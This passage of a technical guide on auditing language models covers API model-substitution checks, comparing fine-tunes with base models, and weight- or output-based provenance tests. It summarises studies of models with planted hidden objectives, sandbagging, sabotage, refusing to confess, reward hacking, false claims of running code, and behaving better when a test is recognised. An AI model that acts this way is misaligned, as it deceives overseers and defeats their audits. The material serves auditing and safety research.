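A *system prompt*, the standing instructions a service adds before the user's message, can change a model's answers without changing its weights. In one of Parikh's tests, asking 31 questions twice identified 98% of models with no system prompt. Adding "You are a helpful assistant." lowered this to 89%, and a short persona lowered it to 86%. Token bills can reveal hidden text. A one-line question was billed as 1,247 input tokens on Grok 4.7 and 12 on GPT-4o. But five models gave the correct date even though their bills showed no extra tokens, so a normal bill doesn't rule out added context.

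Sampling settings also affect how often a model gives each answer. Services usually divide the logits by a *temperature* before converting them to probabilities. If a model outputs "blue" 80% of the time and "red" 20% at temperature 1, halving the temperature squares the ratio from 4:1 to 16:1, and "blue" rises to 94%. An auditor who compares answer frequencies could mistake this change for a different model.

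Fang and colleagues ran 30 tests on honest endpoints with various role prompts and temperatures, some with added reference documents. Their method raised no false alarms, Zhang and colleagues' raised six, and Model Equality Testing, which compares whole distributions of replies, raised 29. Fang and colleagues had to adapt some of the rival methods to this task, and a new system prompt does change the distribution of replies, so the 29 alarms mainly show that Model Equality Testing tests for something different. Knowledge questions also have limits. An honest Kimi K2 failed when told to give approximate answers, and the small GPT-4.1-nano failed at a temperature of 1.

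*Quantisation* stores weights with fewer bits, for example 4 or 8 instead of 16, which makes a model cheaper to run and slightly changes its logits. Fang and colleagues' standard test flagged none of nine quantised endpoints, but a more sensitive question-by-question comparison distinguished four of them from the reference. Zhang and colleagues distinguished 14 of 15 pairs of providers that served the same model, and attribute this to quantisation and differences in the software that runs it. Whether such a result is a false alarm depends on what the provider promised. The difference matters to a customer who paid for full precision, but it isn't evidence that the provider is serving a different model.

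An auditor can best test an innocent explanation for a mismatch by reproducing it on trusted endpoints. One of the four mismatched endpoints Parikh found was labeled Kimi K2.5 but matched the older Kimi K2. It answered without the written reasoning that other providers' copies produced. When Parikh turned reasoning off at those providers, the three copies that gave usable answers also matched Kimi K2, so a different setting probably explains the mismatch. Mistral's own endpoint for Mistral Small 3.2 was also mismatched. It could have been running a newer model under the old name, or the right model with a short hidden prompt. Parikh could not tell which, and also left the case of a DeepSeek endpoint unresolved.

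## Auditing a fine-tuned model from start to finish

An auditor who has the weights of a fine-tune and its base model can use almost every method described so far. Together, these methods produce more leads than anyone could check thoroughly, so it makes sense to start with tests that take little effort and cover many subjects, and save the more demanding ones for the leads that remain.

### The order of work

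| Step | Work | What to record |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Question and reference | Choose the reference model and decide what would count as a finding | Checksums of all the models, known training data, thresholds |
| 2. Replies and logits | Compare replies to a broad set of prompts, run Diff Mining, amplify the logit difference | Prompts, sampling settings, complete token lists |
| 3. Activations and dictionaries | Run the Activation Difference Lens, then train a crosscoder or difference SAE if the leads are still vague | Texts, layers, random seeds, number of latents read |
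| 4. Hypotheses | Turn each lead into a claim that replies could contradict | Every hypothesis and the lead behind it |
| 5. Confirmation | Prompt the unmodified model, then steer | Rates for each model, steering strengths, random directions tried |
| 6. Control | Repeat steps 2 to 5 on clean fine-tunes | Leads that the clean models produced |

The natural reference for a company's customised version of an open model is the open model itself, and for a monthly update it is the last deployed version. The clean fine-tune in step 6 should lack the suspected fault but otherwise match the audited model in its base, training method, general subject and roughly the amount of data. An outside auditor will usually have to train this clean model.

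Suppose a shop has fine-tuned a model for customer service, and Diff Mining finds that the words "refund", "deadline" and "waive" have become more likely. The model may be discouraging customers from claiming refunds they are owed, or it may just have learned the vocabulary of returns. To test this, the auditor writes 200 new messages from customers who qualify for a refund and gives them to the fine-tune, its base model and a clean customer-service fine-tune. Someone who doesn't know which model wrote which reply then counts the discouraging ones. If the rate is 31% for the shop's fine-tune, 4% for the base and 5% for the clean fine-tune, the first hypothesis has good support. If the clean fine-tune's rate is instead 29%, ordinary customer-service training probably explains the change.

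Steering then tests whether the internal lead is connected to the behaviour. If this test fails, the finding from the replies still stands. If steering produces behaviour that has not been seen in the unmodified model, that is only a reason to write more prompts.

### OpenAI's search for the cause of emergent misalignment

Some fine-tuned models behave badly far outside the subject of their training, which researchers call *emergent misalignment*. For example, after training on bad car maintenance advice, GPT-4o suggested that a user who needed money quickly rob a bank. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) looked for the cause by comparing latents before and after such training.

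The researchers trained a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million latents on GPT-4o's middle layer, using pretraining data. They ran the original model and its fine-tunes on 44 prompts likely to bring out misalignment, and ranked the latents by how much their average activation had risen after fine-tuning. They then steered the original model with each of the top 1,000, keeping the strength low enough that no more than 10% of replies were incoherent. Ten latents stood out for causing misalignment in the original model, and suppressing them reduced it in the fine-tunes. The researchers interpreted these ten only at the end, using the texts that activated them.

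The most influential latent, which Wang and colleagues called the "toxic persona" latent, fired on speech by morally dubious characters and on prompts that tell a model to adopt an unrestricted persona. Several others concerned sarcasm. The researchers' explanation is that pretraining teaches a model many characters, and training on bad advice strengthens the ones who would give it, along with the rest of those characters' behavior.

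The toxic persona latent also gave an early warning. When 5% of the training data was insecure code or bad health advice, the latent's activation rose substantially, although the model still scored 0% on the misalignment evaluation. The evaluation first detected a problem at 25% bad data for health advice and 75% for code. The latent's activation also rose in a model that had learned to cheat on programming tasks. That model scored 0% on the same evaluation, but other tests showed that it had become more deceptive.

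Wang and colleagues describe this as a relatively easy audit. They already knew the behaviour and had prompts to elicit it and a grader to detect it, and the fine-tuning was short and narrow. They removed one of these advantages by ranking the latents on the fine-tuning data instead of the 44 prompts. The toxic persona and three sarcasm latents were still among the top 100. An auditor could read 100 descriptions in an afternoon, but would have to decide which to pursue without knowing what behaviour to test for.

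In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) repeated the search on four open models with a stricter reference. They trained one copy of each model on subtly harmful advice about medicine, law or security, and another on sound advice about the same subject. They then subtracted the second copy's latent activations from the first's, to remove changes that came only from learning about the subject. The harmful copies gave misaligned answers 17% to 35% of the time, compared with at most 0.4% for the sound ones.

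Even with this reference, most of the 200 latents that had increased the most had no apparent connection to alignment. Vetter and colleagues chose about 30 latents per model based on their descriptions, and a fifth of these caused misalignment when added to an aligned copy of the model. Adding one latent in Gemma 3 27B made 62% of replies misaligned, well above the rate in any of the harmful fine-tunes. The size of a latent's shift did not predict the effect of steering with it.

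The researchers also steered three of the models with 50 latents chosen at random from the same 200. The random latents produced average misalignment rates of 0.06% to 0.20%, compared with 2.2% to 4.6% for latents chosen by description. An auditor with limited time should choose latents to steer by reading their descriptions rather than by the size of the shift, and should include random ones from the same list as a baseline. However, the researchers knew what kind of description to look for, so an open-ended audit would probably have a lower hit rate.

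### Auditing games

An auditing game tests a whole procedure. One team plants a behaviour in a model, and another tries to find it without knowing what it is. Marks and colleagues ran one in 2025 with a model that exploited flaws in reward models and concealed this aim. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four auditing teams found the hidden objective.

Anthropic researchers had AI agents play the same game in *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025), since people can't replay it once they know the answer. A single agent with chat, interpretability and data-analysis tools found the objective in 13% of attempts, and it tended to fixate on its first ideas. The success rate rose to 42% when many agents worked in parallel and another process combined their findings. Interpretability tools and a search engine for the training data were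 key to finding the objective. The researchers had also used this game to develop the agents, so these rates may overstate the agents' ability.

Partial findings don't necessarily reveal the objective. Shenoy and colleagues applied their introspection adapter to an open reconstruction of the model, the Llama model with 52 planted beliefs from *Diff Mining*. Across 100 questions, the model reported only two of the resulting biases without the adapter. With it, the model reported 16 but never mentioned the aim of raising reward-model scores. An auditor with a list of biases, like one with a list of tokens, still has to infer what connects them.

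The UK AI Security Institute made its game harder by including decoy models. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), the auditors had to find which of five models were *sandbagging*, or deliberately performing below their ability in tests. Two were sandbagging, and the other three performed normally but had odd habits, such as switching languages or overusing double negatives, that the opposing team had added as distractions.

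After 160 person-hours, the auditors had classified one of the five models correctly. They had missed a sandbagger and flagged all three innocent models. In a second phase of 80 person-hours, when they could also fine-tune the models, they classified two correctly. The best way to remove sandbagging was to train on one correct answer to a test question, which restored the full performance of both sandbaggers. This was less reliable for detecting sandbagging, because it sometimes improved the innocent models too.

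A comparison with the base model would also have found the distracting habits, because they too came from training. Such a comparison can show that a model has changed, but not that the change is harmful. The sandbagging models were hardest to catch when they had learned to imitate the answers of a real weaker model, because nothing in their replies was unnatural.

Auditors did much better in a later Anthropic game, although its models did not try to hide. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three versions of Claude Sonnet 4.5 to sabotage Anthropic's work and mixed them with two harmless fine-tunes. Petri, an automated agent that turns short instructions into probing conversations, produced about 2,100 transcripts. A human auditor then correctly identified all five models within two hours.

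The agent alone had identified only one saboteur. It almost always flagged the sabotage when scoring individual transcripts, but averaging the scores over thousands of conversations hid it, because the harmless fine-tunes also misbehaved in various erratic ways. The human succeeded by reading the highest-scoring transcripts. Auditors should therefore look at the extremes of a comparison as well as the averages.

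The choice of reference would also have changed the result. All three saboteurs had much higher misalignment scores than the production version of Sonnet 4.5, so comparing them with it would have exposed them immediately. But the two harmless fine-tunes also scored much higher, so an auditor using only that reference might have flagged all five models as saboteurs.

### Which tools help an investigating agent

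Sheshadri and colleagues built AuditBench to compare tools on many more models. They planted 14 behaviours, including flattery, a secret preference for Russian interests and invented citations, in copies of Llama 3.3 70B. They trained each behaviour in from either example conversations or synthetic documents, and combined each method with two ways of teaching the model not to confess, which made 56 models. One of these ways, KTO, uses confessions as negative examples. Their summary reports that before any training against confessing, models taught from documents confessed in about 51% of tests and those taught from conversations in about 9%. After KTO, the rates were about 2% and 1%.

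An agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. It could always chat with the model, and usually had one additional tool. It made ten guesses at the end of each investigation, which counted as a success if any guess was right.

| Tool added to ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Text completion: the model continues raw text with no chat format, from many prompts written by a helper model | 58.0% |
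| User sampling: the model writes the user's message, in many contexts written by a helper model | 53.2% |
| Prefilling: the model continues a reply that a helper model has begun, for many prompts | 51.6% |
| Any of these three without the helper model | 34.5–35.0% |
| Summaries of Petri conversations | 30.9% |
| Steering the model towards honesty | 22.3% |

Tools that read or change activations helped only with the easiest group, the models that had learned from documents and received the weaker training against confession. They raised the average success rate for that group from 40.2% to 46.9%. For the hardest group, which had learned from conversations and undergone KTO, nine of the 12 tools did worse than chat alone, and none beat it by more than 2.1 percentage points.

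These results provide little evidence about model diffing, because none of the tools compared the model with its base. The autoencoder tool, for example, listed the strongest latents in the suspect model, including any that were just as strong before training. The success rates also don't show how often the agent would wrongly flag a clean model, since AuditBench has no clean models, and they count an attempt as successful even if it includes up to nine wrong guesses. The introspection adapter's lead may be negligible, since it scored 59% and text completion now scores 58%.

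Sheshadri and colleagues found that a tool could produce good evidence without improving the agent's verdict, which they call the *tool-to-agent gap*. They give three reasons:

- **Too little use.** In two thirds of the attempts that offered plain text completion, the agent never tried it. When it had prefilling, it often began the reply with words the model would probably have written anyway.
- **Distraction.** Models steered towards honesty often admitted to faults they didn't have, and the agent pursued them. Agents that read Petri's summaries questioned the model about a third as often as agents with only chat.
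- **Failure to form the right hypothesis.** One model cheated on impossible programming tasks by writing in the expected test results. The autoencoder found latents for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, but the agent asked generic questions about puzzles and code.

The right lead made a large difference in some cases. For a model that opposed AI regulation, the agent succeeded once in 16 attempts when it could only chat, and eight times when it had latents about AI governance to follow up. Another model praised the work of Anthropic's researchers and treated everyone else normally. When it had to write users' messages, it invented users from Anthropic, and the agent learned from these whom to imitate.

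An auditor can reduce the first problem by running each tool automatically on a fixed, varied set of inputs instead of leaving its use to the investigator. To reduce the others, several investigators can work separately from the same evidence and share their hypotheses only afterwards. The agent in these tests was a small model from 2025, so a stronger one might use its tools better. Sheshadri and colleagues expect the gap to narrow somewhat as agents improve.

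### Testing a suspicion by training a few parameters

Once an auditor has a hypothesis, further training offers another way to test it. Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, start from the idea that a model which already has a hidden behaviour should need less training to show it openly. They fine-tune the suspect model and a control on the same blatant examples of the behaviour, but update only a random fraction $p$ of the trainable parameters. After a fixed number of steps $T$, usually 100, a judge model gives each a score $e$ for how strongly it shows the behaviour. Dividing by the score after training all the parameters allows for the fact that some behaviours are harder to learn:

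$$R_p = \frac{e(M_{T,p})}{e(M_{T,1})}$$

If a suspect model scores 6 with 10% of the parameters and 8 with all of them, $R_p$ is 0.75. A control that scores 2 and 8 has an $R_p$ of 0.25, so the suspect learned the behaviour much more readily. If $p$ is too small, neither model learns anything, and if it is too large, both learn the behaviour fully and the difference disappears.

In the first tests, Kane and colleagues trained five small models to misbehave only when the system prompt implied that nobody would review the reply. Each model had a matched control without the behaviour. Ten kinds of prompting attack failed to distinguish the models from their controls. Training 5% of the parameters distinguished all five from their controls, and the auditor didn't need to know the trigger.

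They then separated seven AuditBench models from their base, Qwen3-14B, most clearly at 10% to 20% of the parameters. The training examples showed behaviours related to the planted ones, not the planted behaviours themselves. For the model that opposed AI regulation, the examples were replies that dismissed safety checks and urged rapid deployment. An auditor may therefore need only an approximate hypothesis about the planted behaviour. But Kane and colleagues had selected models that showed their planted behaviour clearly compared with Qwen3-14B, so models with subtler behaviours might be harder to separate. Qwen3-14B was also a looser control than the matched models in the first tests, because it had not undergone the training against confession.

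The method also worked on a behaviour that nobody had planted. An earlier large search had found prompts that made Qwen3.6-35B-A3B claim to have run code it couldn't run, but none that made it lash out in anger or recommend hard drugs. With 5% of the parameters, $R_p$ was 0.64 for the false claims and zero for the other two behaviours. An auditor who has no suitable control model can compare behaviours within one model in this way, but some behaviours are harder to learn than others. Even the small model trained to leave tasks unfinished had difficulty learning that behaviour from the examples.

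Kane and colleagues have not compared the method with others in a realistic audit. The best fraction varied between experiments, so an auditor should choose it using models with known behaviours before testing the suspect model. Trying every fraction on the suspect model and reporting the largest gap would produce false alarms.

### Comparisons in Anthropic's system cards

Developers have begun to compare models' internals in their own safety assessments. *Tim Hua's Shortform* reports that in the comparison for Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* (2025), latents related to evaluations, including one for AI safety, fired more often as post-training went on.

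Anthropic's researchers then used steering to suppress such latents. Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it's being tested* (2025) reports that the model remarked less often that it was in a test and in some cases misbehaved more. It still behaved at least as well as earlier Claude models. A good audit of a fine-tuned model follows the same steps. Here, the comparison identified latents to investigate, and steering tested whether they affected behaviour. Steering also showed that some of the model's good conduct in tests depended on recognising them.

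Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.5 also has a section on unsupervised model diffing. Anthropic reports in its 2026 card for Claude Sonnet 5 that the model is much more likely than its predecessors to mention being tested, and that its internal representations largely distinguish tests from real use. So far, this has had only modest effects on its behaviour.

A model that recognises an audit may hide the behaviour the auditor is trying to confirm, so more realistic prompts can help. Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026), in *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources*, gave Petri real system prompts, tool definitions and codebases for audits of cheating on programming tasks. The average score on their measure of how well audit transcripts pass for real use rose from 4.6% to 32.8%. The rate of cheating did not change significantly, so these models had apparently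 not hidden much of it when given the artificial prompts.

### How often an alarm is right

In most tests of auditing methods, either nearly all the models or about half of them have hidden objectives. Hidden objectives are probably rare in practice, so false alarms matter much more. Suppose 2% of fine-tuned models have one, and an audit flags 90% of those and 5% of the rest. Among 1,000 fine-tuned models, the audit would flag 18 of the 20 with hidden objectives and 49 of the 980 without. Only 18 of the 67 flagged models, or about 27%, would have a hidden objective.

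| Share of fine-tunes that hide an objective | Correct alarms per 1,000 | False alarms per 1,000 | Share of alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 1.8 | 49.9 | 3% |
| 2% | 18 | 49 | 27% |
| 20% | 180 | 40 | 82% |

Nobody knows what share of models have been tampered with, and it depends on where the models come from. An auditor screening a public hub should expect most alarms to be false. An alarm is much more likely to be correct if the model comes from a developer already caught tampering with another model.

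A second test helps if its errors are independent of the first test's. With the same error rates, it would flag about 16 of the 18 guilty models and two or three of the 49 clean ones among the 67 already flagged, so about 87% of the models flagged twice would be guilty. But the Activation Difference Lens and Diff Mining may both flag a clean model for the same reason, such as an unusual but harmless subject in its training data. If the second test flagged 60% of the 49 clean models, only 36% of the models flagged twice would be guilty. Prompting the unmodified model is a better second test because it measures behaviour directly.

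An auditor also needs evidence for the 5% false-alarm rate. If a method raises no alarms on 20 clean fine-tunes, the true rate could still be as high as 14% at 95% confidence. At that rate, only about 12% of the alarms in the main example would be correct. Showing that the rate is below 5% at the same confidence takes 59 clean fine-tunes without an alarm. Few auditors can train that many for a single case, but a laboratory that audits many fine-tunes of the same base model can reuse them.

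### When to stop

The auditor should set the stopping rule before seeing any results, because an unlimited search will eventually find something odd in any model. The rule needs one condition for reporting a problem and another for ending the audit without reporting any.

It is reasonable to conclude that a model has a problem if the unmodified model shows the behaviour on new prompts more often than the base and the clean fine-tunes do, by a margin chosen in advance. The auditor should also state their confidence. In the sandbagging game, the auditors could win only if they gave every sandbagger at least a 90% chance of guilt and every innocent model no more than 50%, with evidence that a referee could follow. This rule penalises both missing a guilty model and accusing everyone.

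An audit can end without a finding when the budget has run out, every lead has a recorded outcome, and auditors have used the same procedure to find a similarly subtle behaviour planted in a test model. Without that last check, they may have found nothing because the procedure is too weak. They should also state which prompts the result covers. If a behaviour never appears in 3,000 independent replies, its rate on that kind of prompt is below about 0.1% with 95% confidence, but it could still be common on prompts that contain an unknown trigger.

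The record should include the hypotheses that failed. An auditor who tests 20 false hypotheses, each with a 5% chance of looking true, has a 64% chance that at least one will look true. A reader who sees only that hypothesis can't account for the other 19.

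## Testing whether one model was derived from another

To audit a fine-tune against its base, an auditor has to know which model the base is. Some developers don't say, and some may claim to have trained a model from scratch when they started from someone else's. A model's origin can determine whether a company has broken a licence. *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena, 2025) explains that it also affects safety. When an audit finds a fault in a base model, an organisation has to work out which of its other models descend from that base and may share the fault.

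### The null hypothesis

Before training starts, software fills a model's weights with random numbers. Zhu and colleagues test the null hypothesis that two models, with weights $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$, began from independently drawn random weights. If so, their trained weights are independent too:

$$H_0: \theta_1 \perp \theta_2$$

This definition treats only the starting weights as random, so two models trained on identical data from different random weights are independent. A model trained to imitate another's answers, a process called distillation, is also independent of it if it began from its own random weights. A model that began from another model's trained weights is not independent of it, however long its developer continued training.

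Rejecting the null hypothesis shows that two models share some history, but not which came first. Vicuna 1.5 and Code Llama are both fine-tunes of Llama 2, so a test of the pair rejects independence even though neither descends from the other. An auditor needs other evidence, such as release dates or documents, to establish which model, if either, was derived from the other.

### An exact test from reordered copies

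Reordering a layer's hidden units leaves the model's output unchanged, and the test relies on this. Before training, every order of the randomly initialized units is equally likely. The usual training methods treat all the units alike, so a reordered start would have led to the same trained model with its units in the new order. Each reordered copy of a trained model was therefore as likely to arise as the model itself, so an unrelated model is no more likely to resemble the original closely than to resemble any one of the copies.

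The auditor can compare models A and B in four steps:

1. Measure the similarity between the weights of A and B.
2. Make $T$ copies of A, each with its hidden units in a new random order.
3. Measure the similarity between each copy and B.
4. Count the copies that are at least as similar to B as A is. If there are $c$ of them, the p-value is

$$p = \frac{1 + c}{T + 1}$$

If A is more similar to B than any of 99 shuffled copies of A are, $p$ is 0.01. This is because, if the models were unrelated, A would be equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the ranking, so its chance of coming first would be exactly 1%. The auditor can generate the controls for this test by shuffling, whereas most statistical tests on models rely on approximations or on a well-chosen set of controls.

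The guarantee holds however B was trained, so A's developer can test a competitor's model without trusting the competitor's account of its training. It does require that A's own training treat hidden units alike, which would not be the case if, for example, the learning rate depended on a unit's position in the layer. Disguising B can hide a real relation from this test, but it can't make unrelated models look related.

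The measure of similarity can be as simple as the distance between the two models' weights. Earlier researchers had rejected that distance as a sign of common descent because some related models are further apart than some unrelated ones. The copies solve this problem by giving each pair its own baseline.

Shuffling is slow when the auditor wants a very small p-value, since a p-value of one in a million takes a million comparisons. Zhu and colleagues therefore devised a faster version. An algorithm pairs each hidden unit in A with a similar one in B, using every unit once. In related models, unit 1 tends to pair with unit 1, unit 2 with unit 2, and so on. If unit $i$ pairs with unit $\pi(i)$ and the layer has $h$ units, the rank correlation between the two orders is

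$$r = 1 - \frac{6\sum_i (\pi(i) - i)^2}{h(h^2 - 1)}$$

If units 1 to 5 pair with units 1, 2, 3, 5 and 4, the sum is 2 and $r$ is $1 - 12/120$, or 0.9. For unrelated models, every pairing is equally likely, so the auditor knows the distribution of $r$ in advance and doesn't need any copies. With 10,000 units, $r$ would fall within about 0.02 of zero 95% of the time, so even a correlation of 0.1 would be overwhelming evidence of a relation.

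Each layer gives a separate p-value. Because the auditor could shuffle each layer without affecting the others, these p-values are independent, and Fisher's method can combine them. It compares $-2\sum_\ell \ln p_\ell$ with a chi-squared distribution that has two degrees of freedom per layer. Two layers with p-values of 0.05 give a combined p-value of about 0.017.

### Results on 210 pairs of models

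Zhu and colleagues applied the tests to 21 public models with the Llama 7B architecture. Of the 210 pairs these models form, 69 are related, and the tests identified all of them. For each related pair, the fast version gave a p-value below $2.2 \times 10^{-308}$, about the smallest number that standard computer arithmetic can represent.

They also tested Miqu, a 70-billion-parameter model that had leaked from the French developer Mistral. Its p-value against Llama 2 70B was just as small, which confirmed that the two are related. Llama 3.1 70B, which has the same design but began from different random weights, had a p-value of 0.571.

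In a harder control, Zhu and colleagues compared two OLMo models that differed only in their random starting weights and the order of their training data. They ran four versions of the test at each of four points in training. One of the 16 p-values was below 0.05, about what chance would produce, so similar training alone didn't make the models look related.

An auditor who tests many pairs has to allow for the number of tests. At the usual threshold of 0.05, the 141 unrelated pairs would produce about seven false accusations. The simplest correction, named after Bonferroni, divides the threshold by the number of tests:

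$$\frac{0.05}{210} \approx 0.00024$$

The chance of any false accusation among all 210 pairs is then at most 5%. With 99 copies, the shuffling test can't produce a p-value below 0.01, so it can't meet this threshold even for an exact duplicate. It would need at least 4,199 copies. The fast version meets the threshold easily. The same correction applies when an auditor compares one suspect model with a long list of possible parents.

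### Models with a changed architecture

The exact test requires two models with the same layout. To compare models with different layouts, Zhu and colleagues use the fact that each hidden unit in most current language models has two sets of incoming weights. One set computes the unit's signal, and the other computes a gate that controls how much of the signal gets through. Rearranging the units moves both sets together.

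The auditor runs both models on the same text and pairs up their hidden units twice, once by gate activations and once by signal activations. The two pairings should agree only by chance if the models are unrelated, but they should match if the models are related, even if the units are in a different order or one model has fewer of them. The rank correlation between the pairings gives a score that works like a p-value.

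This score has not been proven to be a valid p-value, but across the 141 unrelated pairs it was spread almost evenly between 0 and 1, as a true p-value would be. For every related pair, it was again below $2.2 \times 10^{-308}$. It stayed that low when Zhu and colleagues retrained the feed-forward layers of a Llama 2 fine-tune from scratch, one at a time, and tested each retrained layer.

The score can also show which parts of a model came from another. Meta made Llama 3.2 3B by *pruning* Llama 3.1 8B, which means removing some of its layers and hidden units and training what remained. Zhu and colleagues compared each of the larger model's 32 layers with each of the smaller model's 28 and identified the layers Meta had probably kept. At their cut-off of 0.0001, the 896 comparisons should give about 0.09 false matches on average. Within the first layer, the 8,192 hidden units that Meta kept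 were spread throughout the original 14,336.

Some older models, such as GPT-2, have no gates. For these, the auditor trains a small gated layer to imitate one layer from each model, then compares the imitations. The score for GPT-2 and one of its fine-tunes was $3 \times 10^{-61}$, while the score for GPT-2 and its separately trained predecessor was 0.36.

### Testing through answers alone

An auditor without access to the weights has to rely on the models' outputs, but the raw similarity of two models' outputs is a poor indicator of whether one was derived from the other. Zhu and colleagues compared next-token probabilities and found that Llama 2 was closer to the original Llama, which started from different random weights, than to Code Llama, which was fine-tuned from Llama 2.

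Nikolić and colleagues deal with this by comparing the suspected parent with a set of control models. They send short random prompts to the suspect model, the possible parent and the controls. They avoid prompts such as "To be or not to", which nearly every model would continue the same way. For each prompt, they record only the most likely next token. The similarity of two models is the share of the $T$ prompts on which their tokens match:

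$$\mu = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{j=1}^{T} \mathbb{1}\left[f(x_j) = g(x_j)\right]$$

The next step is to test whether the suspect agrees with the possible parent significantly more often than with *every* control. Suppose the suspect matches the possible parent on 46% of 1,000 prompts and three controls on 41%, 33% and 30%. The difference from the closest control is five percentage points with a standard error of about 2.2, which gives a p-value of 0.012. The other two p-values are far smaller.

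The Holm–Bonferroni method sets a separate threshold for each comparison. With three controls, the smallest p-value must be below 0.05/3, the next below 0.05/2 and the largest below 0.05. All three pass, so the test identifies a parent. With 300 prompts and the same percentages, the largest p-value would be about 0.11 and the test would not identify one.

Nikolić and colleagues tried this on two collections of public models. The first had 10 pretrained models and 100 derived ones, with between 1 and 4 billion parameters. The second had 57 pretrained models and 383 derived ones, all with under 1 billion parameters. The test had to pick a parent from all the pretrained models in the collection or report that it found none. *Precision* is the share of reported parents that were correct, and *recall* is the share of derived models whose parent the test correctly identified.

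| Prompts | Precision, larger models | Recall, larger models | Precision, smaller models | Recall, smaller models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 100% | 81% | 95% | 56% |
| 1,000 | 99% | 86% | 94% | 68% |
| 2,000 | 98% | 89% | 92% | 77% |

With 3,000 prompts, precision was 90% to 95% and recall 80% to 90%, so more prompts improve recall at some cost to precision. Precision falls because this test has a different null hypothesis from Zhu and colleagues'. It checks whether the suspect resembles one model more than the others, and with enough prompts it can detect a slight resemblance unrelated to descent. Two medical models trained separately on similar texts could easily have such a resemblance. A p-value of 0.001 on this test is strong evidence of unusual similarity, but whether that similarity indicates descent depends on the controls.

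Poorly chosen controls can make the test flag unrelated models. When Nikolić and colleagues used only four controls, chosen at random, precision fell to 55% for the larger models and below 10% for the smaller ones, which included specialised models for subjects such as medicine and code. An auditor who suspects a coding model therefore needs other coding models as controls. A control that itself descends from the suspected parent instead hides a real relation, because it too resembles the suspect.

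The test is more reliable when the auditor already suspects a particular parent. Precision was then close to 100%, because a false accusation would require the test to pick the wrong model and that model to be the suspect. Choosing prompts on which the candidate parents disagree cut the number needed from 3,000 to 500 with about the same accuracy. All these results are for models of up to 4 billion parameters whose makers weren't trying to hide their origin. Longer post-training, which is now common, could leave less of the parent's behaviour to find.

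### HuRef, REEF and Cisco's toolkit

Other methods compute a *fingerprint* for each model and compare the fingerprints. HuRef (Zeng et al., 2024) uses the directions of a model's weights, which change little during fine-tuning. It compares products of certain matrices because reordering the hidden units doesn't change these products.

Zhu and colleagues found that some other disguises defeat HuRef but not their own test for changed architectures. HuRef also gives a similarity score rather than a p-value, so the auditor has to decide how high a score is suspicious.

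REEF, from 2025, uses the CKA between two models' activations as its fingerprint comparison, so its scores also need control pairs.

Cisco, the networking company, combines several signals in its open-source Model Provenance Kit. The kit computes five scores from the weights:

- how the vectors for different tokens are arranged relative to one another
- how long those vectors are
- the values in the normalisation layers, which rescale activations
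- how the overall size of the weights varies from layer to layer
- the direct similarity of a sample of corresponding weights

A weighted average of these scores runs from 0 to 1, and Cisco treats 0.70 or more as a sign of common origin. It leaves tokenizers out of the average because unrelated models often use the same one. StableLM and Pythia, for example, share a tokenizer but no weights.

Cisco tested the kit on 111 pairs of models, 55 related and 56 unrelated, and it misclassified four. All four involved drastic changes, such as shrinking a 12-layer model to four layers of half the width or rebuilding the whole vocabulary, so they appear to be related pairs that the kit missed. If so, it produced no false matches among the 56 unrelated pairs, but its true false-match rate could still be about 5%. At that rate, a scan against the roughly 150 base models in Cisco's database could produce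 seven or eight false matches for a model unrelated to any of them.

The kit first compares the models' configurations, and Cisco says it can classify two models as related at this stage if their architectures are identical. An auditor should continue past this stage, because the two OLMo models in Zhu and colleagues' control had identical architectures but unrelated weights.

### Nemotron and Qwen

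In August 2026, Cisco and the company VAIL tested whether such fingerprints agree with what a developer has disclosed, using Nemotron, a family of models from the American chipmaker NVIDIA (Chang, Shah and colleagues, 2026, *Models don't have passports*). According to NVIDIA's documentation, some Nemotron models started from the weights of Qwen, a family made by the Chinese company Alibaba. Others started from Meta's Llama or from NVIDIA's own base models.

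The researchers used the weight score from Cisco's kit and VAIL's fingerprint, which is based on the logits a model produces for a fixed set of tokens. With each fingerprint, they listed the models most similar to each Nemotron model and calculated what share of them were Qwen models. Cisco's lists had 15 models from a catalogue of 184, and VAIL's had 100 from a catalogue of 1,159.

| Documented starting weights | Qwen share by Cisco's fingerprint | Qwen share by VAIL's fingerprint |
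|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 20.9% (22 models) | 28.1% (27 models) |
| NVIDIA's own | 11.9% (9 models) | 20.4% (10 models) |
| Llama | 0.0% (6 models) | 3.9% (9 models) |
| Qwen's share of the whole catalogue | 12.0% | 14.9% |

Both methods put the three groups in the order the documentation predicts. When the researchers reassigned the models to groups at random 100,000 times, an order this clear almost never appeared ($p$ = 0.00001 for Cisco's fingerprint and 0.00002 for VAIL's). But some of the models are close variants of one another, so they provide less independent evidence than the same number of unrelated models would.

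Chang and colleagues describe this as agreement with documented lineage, not proof of it. Similar fingerprints can also come from shared training data, tokenizers or teachers. For example, VAIL's fingerprint placed NVIDIA's own base models closer to Qwen than the catalogue average, although they didn't start from Qwen's weights. NVIDIA has used Qwen models to generate training data, which could explain the resemblance, but the study couldn't separate this from other causes.

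The averages are also a poor guide to any single model. The Qwen share measured by VAIL's fingerprint ranged from 0% to 54% for models that started from Qwen and from 1% to 38% for those that started from NVIDIA's own weights, so a Nemotron model with a share of 25% could belong to either group.

Cisco's definition of provenance also differs from Zhu and colleagues'. It requires a causal chain between the trained weights, but counts formal distillation as one. A distilled model could therefore be derived under Cisco's definition and independent under Zhu and colleagues', even if both agreed on the facts. An auditor's report should state which definition it uses.

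### The Solar Open dispute

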